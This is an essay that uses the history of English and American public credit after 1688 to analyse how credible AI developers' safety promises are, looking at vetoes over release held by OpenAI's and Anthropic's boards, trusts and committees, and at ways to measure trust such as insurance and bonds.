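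| Reign | Loans Parliament authorized per year, as a share of the Crown's annual income |
|---|---|
| Charles II, 1672–84 | 5.1% |
| James II, 1685–88 | 5.3% |
| William and Mary, 1688–90 | 74.8% |
| William III, 1699–1700 | 46.4% |

War explains part of the rise but probably not all of it. Parliament was no more involved in Charles II's loans during his war against the Dutch than after it, and the figure for 1699–1700 is from peacetime. Funded debt, which was long-term debt with interest paid from taxes assigned by statute, was zero until 1693. It reached £1.2 million in 1695 and £29.6 million in 1715.

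Lenders benefited because the people who would have to approve any extra taxes had agreed to the loan at the start. Parliament could also refuse loans it did not expect to be able to repay. Cox notes that most constitutions today require the legislature to authorize new debt, while relatively few restrict default.

His logical point holds only when the money has run short. In 1672 Charles II had the money and chose to spend it on his fleet. A Parliament with the power to forbid that could have protected the bankers. A veto over default can therefore restrain a borrower who is able to pay but would rather not. Protecting lenders from a borrower who cannot pay would require a veto over the loan itself, before it is made.

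AI developers' promises raise the same issue. Someone who can block changes to a safety framework holds a veto over default, while someone who can block a training run or a release holds something closer to Parliament's veto over new debt. Suppose a company has promised to protect its most dangerous models against state-backed hackers, but trains such a model before it has the necessary security. Someone with a veto over the framework can stop the company from removing the promise, but the company still can't keep it, and the model's weights can already be stolen. Someone with a veto over the training run could have blocked it until the security was in place.

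A promise not to release a model is easier to protect, because the company can always keep it by doing nothing. But a veto over the company's framework is only useful before the release, because the company cannot recall copies of the model's weights once it has published them.

### Evidence from American state bonds

England is a poor place to measure how much lenders value limits that a borrower places on itself, because the revolution brought a new king, a war and new taxes at the same time. *Do Markets Reward Constitutional Reform?* (Beach, 2017) studies the American states instead. Their debts rose from about $20 million in 1830 to nearly $200 million in 1840, and nine of the 29 states and territories defaulted between 1841 and 1843. From 1842 to 1860, twenty states adopted constitutions or amendments that restricted borrowing. Illinois, for example, allowed its legislature to borrow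 up to $50,000 to cover shortfalls. Borrowing more required a majority in a general election, unless the state was repelling an invasion. This gave Illinois voters a veto over debt above the limit, the kind of veto that Cox thinks mattered in England.

Beach collected state bond prices from 1843 to 1860. When a bond's price rises, investors accept a lower return, so the state can borrow more cheaply. Beach compared the change in a state's bond prices in the year after reform with the change in other bonds over the same months, which removes the effect of a general boom or panic. It also helped that states reformed at different times, partly because constitutional conventions were slow and unpredictable. New Jersey took four months to get from its convention to a new constitution, and Ohio took 13.

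Bond prices rose by about 2 percent on average after reform, a result of borderline statistical significance. Prices rose by about 12 percent for states that had defaulted but fell by about 4 percent for states that never had. When Beach allowed for each state's own trend over time, the rise shrank to 4 percent and the fall to 1 percent.

Beach's explanation is that the defaulters had the most trust to regain, while investors in other states may have wondered why a sound borrower suddenly wanted a debt limit. The rise is the more convincing finding because it came promptly after reform. The fall took about six months to appear, and Beach advises caution about it. The sample is also small, since only nine states have bond prices from both before and after reform. And investors may have valued the debt limit without trusting the legislators any more than before, because a limit on new debt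 makes existing bonds safer by reducing the number of later creditors who will compete for the same taxes.

This result gives little support to a safety framework that a company can amend alone. The Illinois legislature needed voters' approval to lift its borrowing limit, but Anthropic's board could revise its policy eight times in under three years. If the finding applies to AI companies at all, a company that has already disappointed people would gain the most from a limit it could not lift alone.

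### Boards that founders choose

Most frontier developers have no such limit. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, hold a majority of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI. These men can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee management. Google DeepMind's safety framework leaves approval to governance bodies within Google.

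The directors still have legal duties, and one who resigns in protest can embarrass a company. But they are weak veto holders because, much like the members of Parliament for James II's rechartered boroughs, they owe their seats to the person they would have to restrain. Founder control is also fairly common among technology companies. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 15 of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, which usually leaves the founders with most of the votes.

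### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI had, on paper, about as strong a check as any developer. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and its duty was to a mission of benefiting humanity. The directors chose their own successors, and investors could not remove them. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had a seat on the board but did not control a majority.

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

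There was little doubt about the board's legal power, but if the directors had insisted on using it, they might have been left in charge of a company with hardly any staff, while its former employees built the same models at Microsoft. North and Weingast's idea of a self-enforcing bargain helps explain what went wrong. The settlement of 1689 lasted because the king and Parliament both did better by keeping to it. At OpenAI, the employees and investors, who could do the most damage, thought they would do better if the board lost. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

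Still, this tested whether the board could dismiss a chief executive, not whether it could stop a release. An independent review later found that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety. The directors had also explained very little to the staff. A board that publicly named a dangerous model and refused to release it might have found more support. Dismissal was the most drastic measure the directors had, and it was hard to apply gradually.

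Altman's victory was incomplete, since he stayed off the board until March 2024 and Adam D'Angelo, who had voted against him, kept his seat. But the directors who then oversaw Altman had seen the others who voted against him lose their seats.

### OpenAI's foundation and two attorneys general

OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent of a new public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The foundation received the right to appoint and remove all of the corporation's directors.

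The foundation's Safety and Security Committee, led by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, is the important body for decisions about models. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the chief executive or a deputy decides whether to release a model, on the advice of an internal safety group. Proposed changes to the framework follow the same process. But the committee can reverse these decisions, and it can halt a release even when the framework would permit it. No other developer has given a named committee as clear a power to stop a release.

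The committee's members come from the foundation, so the promiser does not formally choose them. But at the time of the reorganization, the foundation and the corporation had the same directors, including Altman, except that Kolter sat only on the foundation's board. A committee drawn from those directors is more independent than a group of managers, but much less separate from the promiser than Parliament was from the king.

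The attorneys general of Delaware and California are elected by their states' voters and are independent of OpenAI. Because they supervise charities, OpenAI needed to know that they would not oppose its plans. In return for not objecting, they obtained several commitments. The corporation's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns when they decide on safety and security. The safety and security committee stays with the foundation and keeps its power to halt a release. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

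OpenAI made these concessions for much the same reason that William accepted Parliament's control of the debt in 1693. Each needed something that the other side could withhold. But William would soon need more money, whereas OpenAI got the reorganization it wanted in one step. The attorneys general can still go to court if the company breaks its undertakings, but OpenAI does not need their consent to release a model or to rewrite the safety framework in ways that do not affect governance.

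### Anthropic's trust before and after the listing

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has its own kind of veto holder, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who are meant to be insulated from any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the number of directors the trust could elect was to grow gradually, and it now chooses a majority.

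Anthropic's board selected the first trustees, and the trustees have since elected their own successors, so the founders do not appoint the current ones. According to Lichtenberg, four of the five seats were filled in October 2026. Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

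The trust exercises most of its power through the directors it picks. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and another senior officer decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate and informed the board and the trust before going ahead. The board approved changes to the framework after consulting the trust, which could only advise. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

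The important exception is that version 3.0 requires the trust's approval when Anthropic goes ahead with a risky step largely because of its rivals. The company's promises to delay do not cover this kind of race.

The right to fill a majority of board seats also gives less control when one of those seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the LessWrong user loops, describes the board as it stood in early October. The trust had the right to fill four of seven seats but had filled only three. Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of the founders, held the seats elected by common shareholders, and investors had elected one more director. If the board had split three to three, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have had the deciding vote. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the fourth seat.

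It is harder to find out how the company could override the trust. Anthropic has said since 2023 that large enough majorities of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. An earlier analysis, *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, found that amending the certificate to alter the trust also required votes from at least 75 percent of the board. This requirement would protect the trust well once it had elected most of the directors. But loops found no provision in the later certificate that let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such provision must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

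The listing in November 2026 changed who could overrule whom at Anthropic. Before it, the company asked its shareholders to approve a special class of stock for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. According to Anthropic's preliminary prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of every director whom the trust does not choose. Other employees receive shares with voting rights only on limited matters.

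*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This gives Anthropic's staff a formal role somewhat like the one OpenAI's staff took in 2023, and it is a check on founders who want to go ahead against their own researchers' wishes. But the company hires and pays the staff, and many of them own stock that would lose value if the trust blocked an important release. The trust is weakest when the founders and staff both want to go ahead.

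The public has even less say. Anthropic told buyers of its ordinary shares that their votes would generally not affect any outcome. This may be good for safety, since shareholders impatient for profit cannot force the founders to rush. It also means the founders and the trust together choose every director. Delaware law requires the directors to consider everyone the company's conduct materially affects, but only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, so a hospital patient or a foreign regulator cannot.

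Lichtenberg explains that the founders lose their special share, and the control it gives them, once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. All seven were members when Anthropic went public. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

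## How interest rates show when a promise was believed

Parliament's new powers could reassure only lenders who noticed them and expected them to last. Nobody surveyed lenders in the 1690s, but records of their loan terms survive. A lender who doubts a borrower can charge a risk premium, extra interest to make up for the chance of not being repaid. A falling interest rate is therefore a sign of growing trust, provided nothing else pushed it down.

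Suppose a merchant can earn a safe 4 percent by lending in Holland. He thinks there is a probability p that the English king will repay nothing at the end of the year. If r is the safe rate and i is the rate the king offers, the loan is worth making when

(1 − p)(1 + i) ≥ 1 + r.

If the lowest rate the merchant will accept is 14 percent, the two sides are equal at that rate, and p is 1 − 1.04/1.14, or about 8.8 percent. If the lowest rate he will accept is 8 percent, p is about 3.7 percent.

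However, the rate alone is not enough to work out p. If the merchant expects to recover half his money after a default, the same 14 percent implies a 17.5 percent chance of one. If safe loans pay 7 percent instead of 4, it implies only about 6 percent. The rate may also include compensation for inflation or for the difficulty of reselling the loan. War changes nearly all of these at once. It makes default more likely, often raises prices, and forces the government to borrow so much that it must offer higher rates to attract people who would rather keep their money elsewhere.

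### From 14 percent to 3 percent

Just before the revolution, according to North and Weingast, the Crown owed about £1 million, between 2 and 3 percent of a year's national income. It could borrow only small sums for short periods, at 6 to 30 percent interest, while the Dutch were borrowing £5 million long-term at 4 percent. By 1697, after nine years of war with France, the government owed £16.7 million, about 40 percent of national income. By 1720 it owed £54 million, roughly a year's national income, but the rate on new long-term loans had fallen.

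| Date of loan | Amount | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| January 1693 | £723,394 | 14% |
| March 1694 | £1,000,000 | 14% |
| March 1694 | £1,200,000 | 8% |
| April 1697 | £1,400,000 | 6.3% |
| July 1698 | £2,000,000 | 8% |
| March 1707 | £1,155,000 | 6.25% |
| July 1721 | £500,000 | 5% |
| March 1728 | £1,750,000 | 4% |
| May 1731 | £800,000 | 3% |
| June 1739 | £300,000 | 3% |

A borrower who suddenly wants many times more money usually has to pay a higher interest rate. The English government ended up paying a lower one, and North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to see it as a much safer borrower. They add that the government did not cheat its lenders by using inflation to repay them in money that bought less. Prices rose by about a fifth between 1690 and 1710 but came back down over the next twenty years.

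The table probably exaggerates how much trust grew. In March 1694 the same king and Parliament borrowed at both 14 and 8 percent, so lenders' opinion of the government can't explain the difference. The terms of the loans explain much of it. The 14 percent loan was a lottery whose tickets paid out for sixteen years and then became worthless. Each payment therefore returned some of the lender's own capital, and the true rate was between 11 and 12 percent. The 8 percent lenders also received the valuable right to form the Bank of England.

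Price changes make the later interest rates harder to interpret too. North and Weingast's price index rose by about 2.3 percent a year from 1688 to 1697 and fell by about 1.3 percent a year from 1710 to 1730. If lenders had expected each trend to continue, they would have expected to gain about 4 percent a year in purchasing power from both the 6.3 percent loan of 1697 and the 3 percent loan of 1731. Few lenders can have simply assumed that prices would keep changing at the same rate, especially in wartime, but some of the decline in interest rates after 1697 may reflect changes in prices rather than in trust.

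### Four decades of expensive borrowing

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run. They found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the 1688 revolution, partly because of wars and political instability. British rates rose and fell with Dutch ones and were no lower than those of European countries that gave property weaker protection. Britain also owed less per head than Holland until around 1780. Their 2004 working paper reported that the risk premium on British debt increased in the decades after the revolution.

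The link with Dutch rates suggests that much of the eventual fall came from cheaper capital abroad, which would have helped any borrower who could get it. *The Interest Rate Effect of Dutch Money in Eighteenth-Century Britain* (Oppers 1993) gives a later example. Dutch investors helped to finance British deficits from the 1720s to the late 1770s. After 1780 they stopped supplying new capital, and British interest rates became much more sensitive to government borrowing. Britain had the same constitution throughout, so a change in the supply of foreign capital was enough to change the interest the government paid.

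But lenders' trust should affect the gap between British and Dutch rates, which can narrow even while the two rates move together. Sussman and Yafeh's measure of the British rate also responds slowly when lenders' trust changes, because they divided the interest the government paid each year by its total debt. Suppose a government borrows £10 million at 10 percent during a war and another £2 million at 5 percent afterwards. The new lenders trust it enough to accept 5 percent, but the average rate is still about 9.2 percent. The average can stay high for years unless the government refinances its old loans.

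Lenders had another reason to charge high interest rates in these decades. James II and later his son claimed the throne from exile, with help from France and from supporters in Britain known as Jacobites. A restored Stuart king would have had little reason to repay money that people had lent to keep him out. Lenders may therefore have trusted Parliament to keep its word but doubted that its settlement would survive.

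*Revolution, Restoration, and Debt Repudiation* (Wells and Wills, 2000) tested this possibility and found that threats to the new institutions caused turmoil in the financial markets. Its evidence also fits the view that the institutional changes of the 1690s led London's capital market to grow. The turmoil supports North and Weingast's argument, because investors who thought the settlement worthless would not have cared whether it fell. However, a Jacobite invasion would also have meant civil war, lost trade and uncollected taxes, which would have given investors reason to panic even if they had never considered Parliament's powers.

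Sussman and Yafeh found a similar pattern outside Britain. In *Institutions, deficits, and wars*, which uses cases from the 1690s to the 1990s, they report that wars and instability consistently moved borrowing costs, while institutional reforms usually did not in the short run. In *Institutions, reforms and country risk lessons from Japanese government debt* (2000), they studied Japanese bonds traded in London between 1870 and 1914. Investors did not respond immediately to most of Japan's new institutions, but the risk premium fell significantly when Japan adopted the gold standard, a promise to exchange its currency for a fixed amount of gold. Some military successes, especially the victory over Russia, also made it easier for Japan to borrow.

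London investors would have struggled to judge from a distance whether a new court or ministry in Tokyo worked as intended, but they could easily find out whether Japan still exchanged its money for gold at the promised rate. The American debt limits that Beach studied were also fairly simple rules, and the bonds of states that had defaulted rose in price promptly after reform. If the same holds for AI, a developer should expect less immediate trust from adding a committee than from adopting a rule whose breach anyone could spot.

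### The City's 4 percent

Several historians think that the conditions for cheap credit existed before the revolution of 1688. Gregory Clark found no break in the return on private capital at that point. Records from Child's Bank in London suggest that private borrowers paid higher interest rates after the revolution than the 1680s average of about 4.55 percent. Murrell (2009), in *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development*, searched more than fifty series of social and economic data for abrupt changes. He found change throughout the second half of the seventeenth century and nothing special about the years after 1688.

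These findings count against North and Weingast's broader claim that the revolution made private property more secure. If landowners and merchants had feared confiscation, private returns should have fallen once the fear lifted. The findings weaken the narrower claim about lending to the government less. If anything, steady private returns support it, because they make it harder to attribute a fall in the government's rate to a general fall in borrowing costs across England.

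Stephan Epstein, whom Cox quotes, thought that rates fell after 1700 simply because England belatedly adopted the continental practice of backing long-term debt with the state's general revenue. In the early 1690s the Crown was still paying 10 percent on short-term loans, while the Dutch Republic could borrow long-term at 3 to 3.75 percent, Venice at 4 to 5, France at 5 and Habsburg Austria at 5 to 6.

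Cox replies that William III understood long-term debt. Continental kings could back such debt because they had broken their parliaments and controlled their taxes. English kings had not, so investors doubted that the Crown could raise more money if a tax fell short, a political problem that lasted until the bargain of 1693. This is a good answer to the charge that England lacked only technique. It also means that a king could borrow cheaply without a parliament's consent, since France did so at half the English rate.

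The evidence hardest to reconcile with North and Weingast's argument comes from the Corporation of London, the body of merchants that governed the City. It borrowed from residents mostly on its reputation. Sussman (2019), in *The Financial Development of London in the 17th Century Revisited*, calculated its interest rates from account books covering 1638 to 1683. Rates fell by 3.5 percentage points over the period, reaching 4 percent in 1680, close to what the province of Holland paid. Sussman attributes about 55 percent of the fall to lower Dutch rates and closer ties between the two markets, and the rest to greater liquidity, meaning that lenders could more easily turn their loans back into cash.

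In 1683 the Corporation stopped paying interest on its unsecured debt. It owed more than £600,000, and the cost of rebuilding after the Great Fire of 1666 had overwhelmed its income. Lenders had hardly expected this. The Corporation paid 4 percent in 1680 and only 5 percent in 1682, when it was borrowing heavily to avoid default. With a safe rate of 4 percent, these rates imply that lenders saw no chance of total loss in 1680 and a yearly chance of just under 1 percent in 1682.

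Lenders could have judged the risk sensibly and still lost money in a single default, but a premium of zero did not compensate them for even a small risk. They could usually ask for their money back after six months, and many may have expected to withdraw it before any default. The aldermen, who ran the City and were best placed to see its accounts, held their loans for about 40 percent less time than guild members did. Widows held theirs about 30 percent longer than guild members, though they may simply have wanted a steady income.

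The Corporation's accounts also show how much a crisis can change the value of a reputation. In normal times its lenders charged about the same for unsecured loans as for loans backed by a tax. In the crisis of 1672, when Charles II stopped paying the bankers, they wanted almost a percentage point more for unsecured loans. Rates from the calm years alone would therefore have suggested that the tax added nothing.

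By contrast, lenders doubted the government after 1688, but it paid them. Murrell argues that England came closer to bankruptcy between 1690 and 1715 than it had in the 1670s, yet it never declared an official halt to payments. He thinks this was because Crown and Parliament had stopped fighting over the basic nature of the state, so neither had a reason to use default against the other. A lender who judged by interest rates alone would have preferred the Corporation in 1680 to the government in 1694, and would have lost money as a result.

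### Lending less instead of charging more

Charging a doubtful borrower a higher interest rate can make default more likely. In James Robinson's model, which Cox describes, lenders therefore respond to the danger of default entirely by rationing credit. They lend less, or for a shorter time, instead of raising the rate.

The condition for keeping a promise shows why. Let C be the total future cost to the king of a default, b · d/(1 − d). If he borrows L at a rate i, he owes L(1 + i), and keeping that money is his gain from default. He therefore repays only if

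L(1 + i) ≤ C.

Suppose the king's credit is worth C = £1,100 to him. At 10 percent interest, the merchant can safely lend £1,000. At 30 percent he can safely lend only £846, because with a larger loan the king would owe more than C. A merchant who grows nervous should therefore cut the loan rather than raise the rate. If all lenders do this, a trusted king and a distrusted one pay the same rate and differ only in how much they can borrow.

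The bankers who refused Charles II a loan in 1671 behaved much as the model predicts. They could have asked for a high rate, such as 30 percent, but because they refused, historians have no interest rate to find. The records also lack a rate when a borrower turns down an offer as too expensive. English law made private lenders more likely to refuse by capping interest at 6 percent from 1651, so they could do little about a risky customer except lend less or nothing.

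Cox prefers a model by Parikshit Ghosh, Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray in which lenders both ration credit and raise interest rates, but rely mainly on rationing. He doubts that lenders use rationing alone. Using plausible figures for the 1690s, he calculates that the percentage change in the size of loans should have been at least twice that in the interest rate. On that reasoning, historians should look first at how much the government could borrow.

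Short-term debt stayed at about £1 million from the mid-1630s until the revolution, then grew roughly fivefold by 1695. Funded debt rose from nothing in 1693 to £4.1 million in 1705 and £29.6 million in 1715.

Part of the growth must reflect a wartime government's greater need to borrow. But the early Stuarts had also wanted more money, badly enough to extort it, so a lack of need can't explain why earlier debts were so small. Lenders had become willing to lend more. However, in 1695 more than half of the government's £8.4 million debt was still short-term, which suggests that many lenders wanted a chance to get out. Most of the funded debt arrived after 1705, more than fifteen years after the revolution. The volume of lending also can't show whether lenders were reassured by Parliament's veto, the new taxes or the party in power.

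Cox then returns to interest rates and separates long-term loans from short-term ones, which earlier studies had combined. Before 1693 nobody would willingly lend to the Crown long-term, so the rate was in effect prohibitive. Using Sussman and Yafeh's own figures, he shows that the cost of long-term debt fell every year, from 13.5 percent in 1694 to 8.5 percent in 1699. He cites the political scientist Michael Tomz, who found that new government borrowers pay a premium until lenders get to know them. Short-term rates fell from 10 percent in the early 1690s to between 7 and 9 percent later in the decade.

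Separating short loans from long ones does weaken Sussman and Yafeh's case, because comparing the short loans of the 1680s with the long loans of 1694 can make it look as if trust had fallen, when lenders had just agreed to make long loans they had always refused. But Cox's short-term comparison uses the wrong baseline, because it starts in the early 1690s, after the revolution and in the middle of a war. Charles II's Treasury had borrowed at 8 percent in the mid-1670s, so 7 to 9 percent was roughly a return to the old rate, though for several times as much money. The long-term rate is also an average, so part of its fall came from the government adding cheaper loans, such as the Bank of England's, to the expensive ones of 1693 and 1694.

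The evidence as a whole supports a fairly modest version of North and Weingast's claim. Within a decade of the revolution, lenders lent the government far more money than before, and for longer. But for a generation they still considered these loans risky and charged higher interest because of it.

### Who would put a price on a safety promise

People whom a dangerous AI model might harm do not lend money to its developer, so interest rates cannot show whether they believe its promises. An insurer comes closest to the lender's position, because if it agrees to pay for harm that a model causes, it loses money when the developer is less careful than promised.

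Suppose an insurer charges a developer $10 million a year for liability cover. The developer then promises to test every model for dangerous capabilities before release, and the insurer cuts the price to $6 million. The insurer evidently believes the promise and thinks testing works. If the price stays at $10 million, the insurer may doubt the promise, or believe it but think the tests useless. One way to tell which is to check what it charges a similar developer whose testing it has verified.

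Insurers seem to be rationing cover for AI, much as lenders once rationed credit. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Those exclusions would mainly affect companies that use AI, but the newspaper had reported a month earlier that developers were also struggling to get enough cover. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million for newer AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Either amount is small compared with the harm that safety frameworks describe.

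An insurer's refusal to cover a developer is weak evidence about any particular promise. The insurer may refuse even a developer it trusts completely, because it has no idea how likely a disaster is or because it fears that a single faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once.

Share prices are much easier to find, but they measure what investors expect to earn. A company's shares can rise when it drops a safety promise, even if everyone agrees that the world has become more dangerous. Let g be what shareholders gain from an earlier release, and q the increase in the chance of a catastrophe. Let H be the harm a catastrophe would do, and V the value of the company. Shareholders cannot lose more than the whole company, so the change in its value is at best

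g − q · min(H, V).

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion gains $15 billion by dropping its promise, but doing so adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $5 trillion. Shareholders' expected loss is 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so the shares rise by $5 billion in total. Everyone else bears an expected loss of $40 billion. This assumes that courts could trace the harm to the company and make it pay everything it had. Otherwise, the shares would rise further.

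Investors might also take a dropped promise as good news about something else, for example that the company has a better model than they thought and is eager to sell it. The price would barely move if investors had never believed the promise, or if they had believed it but did not think it affected profits.

There is little direct evidence from AI companies so far. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause nine months before its shares were listed, so there was no public share price to react. Its shares jumped on the day it announced the November training delay, though one would expect them to fall if investors saw only six weeks of lost progress. Perhaps investors thought the delay would prevent a costly accident, or that the laws Amodei was calling for would slow rivals as well. One day's price change in a newly listed share isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, particularly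 without subtracting the change in similar companies' shares that day, as Beach did with American bonds.

The prices of a company's ordinary bonds should respond more to the danger of an early release, and less to the potential gain, than its share price does. Bondholders receive a fixed payment however profitable the release is, but they can lose their money if an accident ruins the company. This gives bonds an advantage over shares as a measure of whether a safety promise was believed, though most changes in their prices have causes unrelated to safety, such as how much the company has spent on data centres.

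A developer could find out how much investors believe a safety promise by selling two bonds. The bonds would be identical, except that one would pay an extra percentage point of interest in any year when the developer broke the promise or weakened its terms. If investors accepted 0.3 points less in ordinary interest on that bond, they would be putting the yearly chance of reneging at roughly 30 percent. An outside body would have to decide whether a breach had occurred, so the developer would have to state the promise precisely enough for that body to rule on it. Many safety frameworks are not that precise.

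Forecasters can estimate the chance of a breach without anyone issuing a bond, but their answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. A forecaster asked in September 2023 whether Anthropic would still be promising, in late 2026, to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind would have been right to say no. If the question was instead whether Anthropic would violate whatever policy was in force at the time, the forecaster could have correctly predicted that the company would keep amending its policy, and so thought it unlikely to break it. Only the first question matters to an outsider relying on the pause. Forecasts made when no rival is close also deserve some caution, just as lenders could learn little about 1672 from the Corporation's rates in calm years.

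Surveys are the only one of these measures that reaches the general public directly. A Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025 found that 59 percent of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The figure was 55 percent among the AI experts surveyed, so greater knowledge of the field went with only slightly more confidence.

Pew asked its questions in 2024, well before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it asked about companies in general. Someone can distrust the industry and still believe that one company will publish its test results on time. Survey respondents also lose nothing by being wrong, whereas the Corporation's lenders risked their own money and still weren't careful enough. A more useful survey would name a company and a promise, and ask people before and after the company rewrote that promise whether they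 expected it to hold back a dangerous model while a rival released one.

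## Whether those with a veto want the promise kept

Parliament's veto made lending to the English government safer only if Parliament wanted lenders repaid. Stasavage points out that most members were landowners, who paid the land tax that helped to service the debt, and that relatively few belonged to the financial community that had lent the money. A default would have let these landowners cut their own taxes, so it is puzzling that lenders did better once they had more power.

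### Landowners and lenders

Stasavage adapts a model by the economists Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini, in which a legislature decides how to split taxes between land and capital. A default counts as a heavy one-off tax on capital. The median legislator, who has as many colleagues on one side of him as on the other, decides the outcome. If he owns mostly government bonds, the legislature will repay even when no king or second chamber could stop it from defaulting. A second chamber full of landowners gives lenders little extra protection if he owns mostly land.

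Stasavage therefore thinks that counting vetoes is not enough. He proposes three alternative conditions, any one of which should make repayment credible:

- Lenders control every veto holder.
- Lenders control at least one veto holder, and the government has delegated the management of its debt to a separate body, such as the Bank of England, that can withhold money after a default.
- Lenders belong to a cross-issue coalition, an alliance whose members support each other on different questions. The coalition votes together and controls every veto holder, or just one if there is delegation.

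Unless a government delegates powers to a separate body, lenders need supporters in every body with a veto, because any one of them can cause a default by refusing new money when a tax falls short. Once those powers are delegated, a single chamber that supports the lenders can stop the others from taking them away.

In France, a parliament might have made things worse for the Crown's lenders. In 1715, with the Crown deep in debt, several ministers urged the regent to call the Estates General, a national assembly that had not met for a century. One of them, the duc de Saint-Simon, wanted the assembly because he expected it to choose bankruptcy over new taxes, which would spare the regent the blame. He reasoned that most deputies would come from the provinces, while the lenders were financiers and office-holders in Paris. The regent defaulted without calling the assembly, so nobody knows whether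 Saint-Simon was right, but he was well placed to judge.

Stasavage later compared European states from the thirteenth to the eighteenth century. He explains in the University of Oxford's *Parliamentary Culture and Public Credit* that city-states borrowed earlier and more cheaply than larger states, largely because the merchants who lent the money also ran the town councils. Among the larger states, those with active parliaments had no better access to credit, on average, than those with weak parliaments or none, which suggests that a veto is not enough by itself.

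### The Whig bargain

Financiers held only about 10 to 15 percent of the seats in the House of Commons. Suppose it had 500 members, 70 of them financiers and 430 landowners. If the debt were the only issue, the landowners could outvote the financiers 430 to 70 and default. But suppose 200 of the landowners care more about keeping a Catholic off the throne than about a few pounds of land tax, while the other 230 would leave the succession as it is. If the 200 agree to vote for repaying the debt in return for the financiers' support on the succession, the alliance wins both votes by 270 to 230.

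Stasavage argues that the Whig party rested on a bargain of this kind. Most Whigs were landowners, but the party backed the Bank of England and used land taxes to pay the government's lenders. It also favoured toleration for Protestants outside the Church of England, a law against a Catholic monarch, and war against France. The Tories leaned the other way on finance, toleration, the succession and the war. The Whig causes also supported one another. Many people expected the exiled Stuart claimant to renounce every debt incurred since the revolution, so lenders had their own reason to want him kept off the throne.

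Such a bargain has its own time inconsistency problem. Once the financiers had helped settle the succession, Whig landowners could have gained by voting to default. Party discipline made that harder. Whig leaders had a large say in who stood for election, and regional organizers made sure members turned up to vote. A member who defied the party could lose his place in the Kit-Cat Club or the Hanover Club, where Whigs settled their policy. It also helped that English voters had long since stopped giving their representatives binding instructions, which left members free to trade votes.

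The voting records fit this account. Between 1689 and 1715, more than 85 percent of members of the Commons never crossed party lines in the votes historians can study. In the Lords, 71 percent stayed with one party across seven votes. These figures may overstate everyday loyalty if the surviving lists mostly record bitter fights. A better sign of discipline is that the Whig majority of 1708 to 1710 raised the land tax, although most of its members had to pay it.

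Stasavage accepts that the financiers won some support through patronage, but notes that anyone relying on it would have paid both parties. The financiers mostly sided with the Whigs. Between 1694 and 1715, 30 directors of the Bank of England were Whigs and 3 were Tories, and Whigs outnumbered Tories among its shareholders by more than two to one.

### The Tories take over

If the Whigs kept lenders safe, lenders should have become nervous when the Whigs lost power. In 1710 Queen Anne replaced her Whig ministers with Tories, and in October the Tories won a landslide in the Commons. Bank of England stock fell by 20 percent between July and the beginning of November. People at the time blamed fears that the Tories would attack the Bank's privileges. The interest rate on new government loans also rose. War can't easily explain the timing, because England had been fighting since 1702.

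The lenders had reason to worry. In 1711 the government could not keep up with the navy's short-term debts, so Parliament passed an act that offered the creditors shares in a new South Sea Company. Creditors could refuse, but the act made no other provision for paying them. This was reneging, and Parliament's veto did not prevent it, because Parliament agreed to the change.

Stasavage also ran a regression on the interest rates of long-term loans from 1690 to 1730. He scored party control from 0, when the Whigs held neither house of Parliament, to 2, when they held both. He then allowed for inflation, the amount borrowed, whether the loan was a lottery, and a steady trend over time. Each house the Whigs controlled went with a rate about 1.04 percentage points lower. Moving from complete Tory control to complete Whig control therefore meant a rate about 2 points lower, or £20,000 a year on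 a loan of £1 million. (A sentence in his manuscript gives the opposite direction, but the table of results is clear.)

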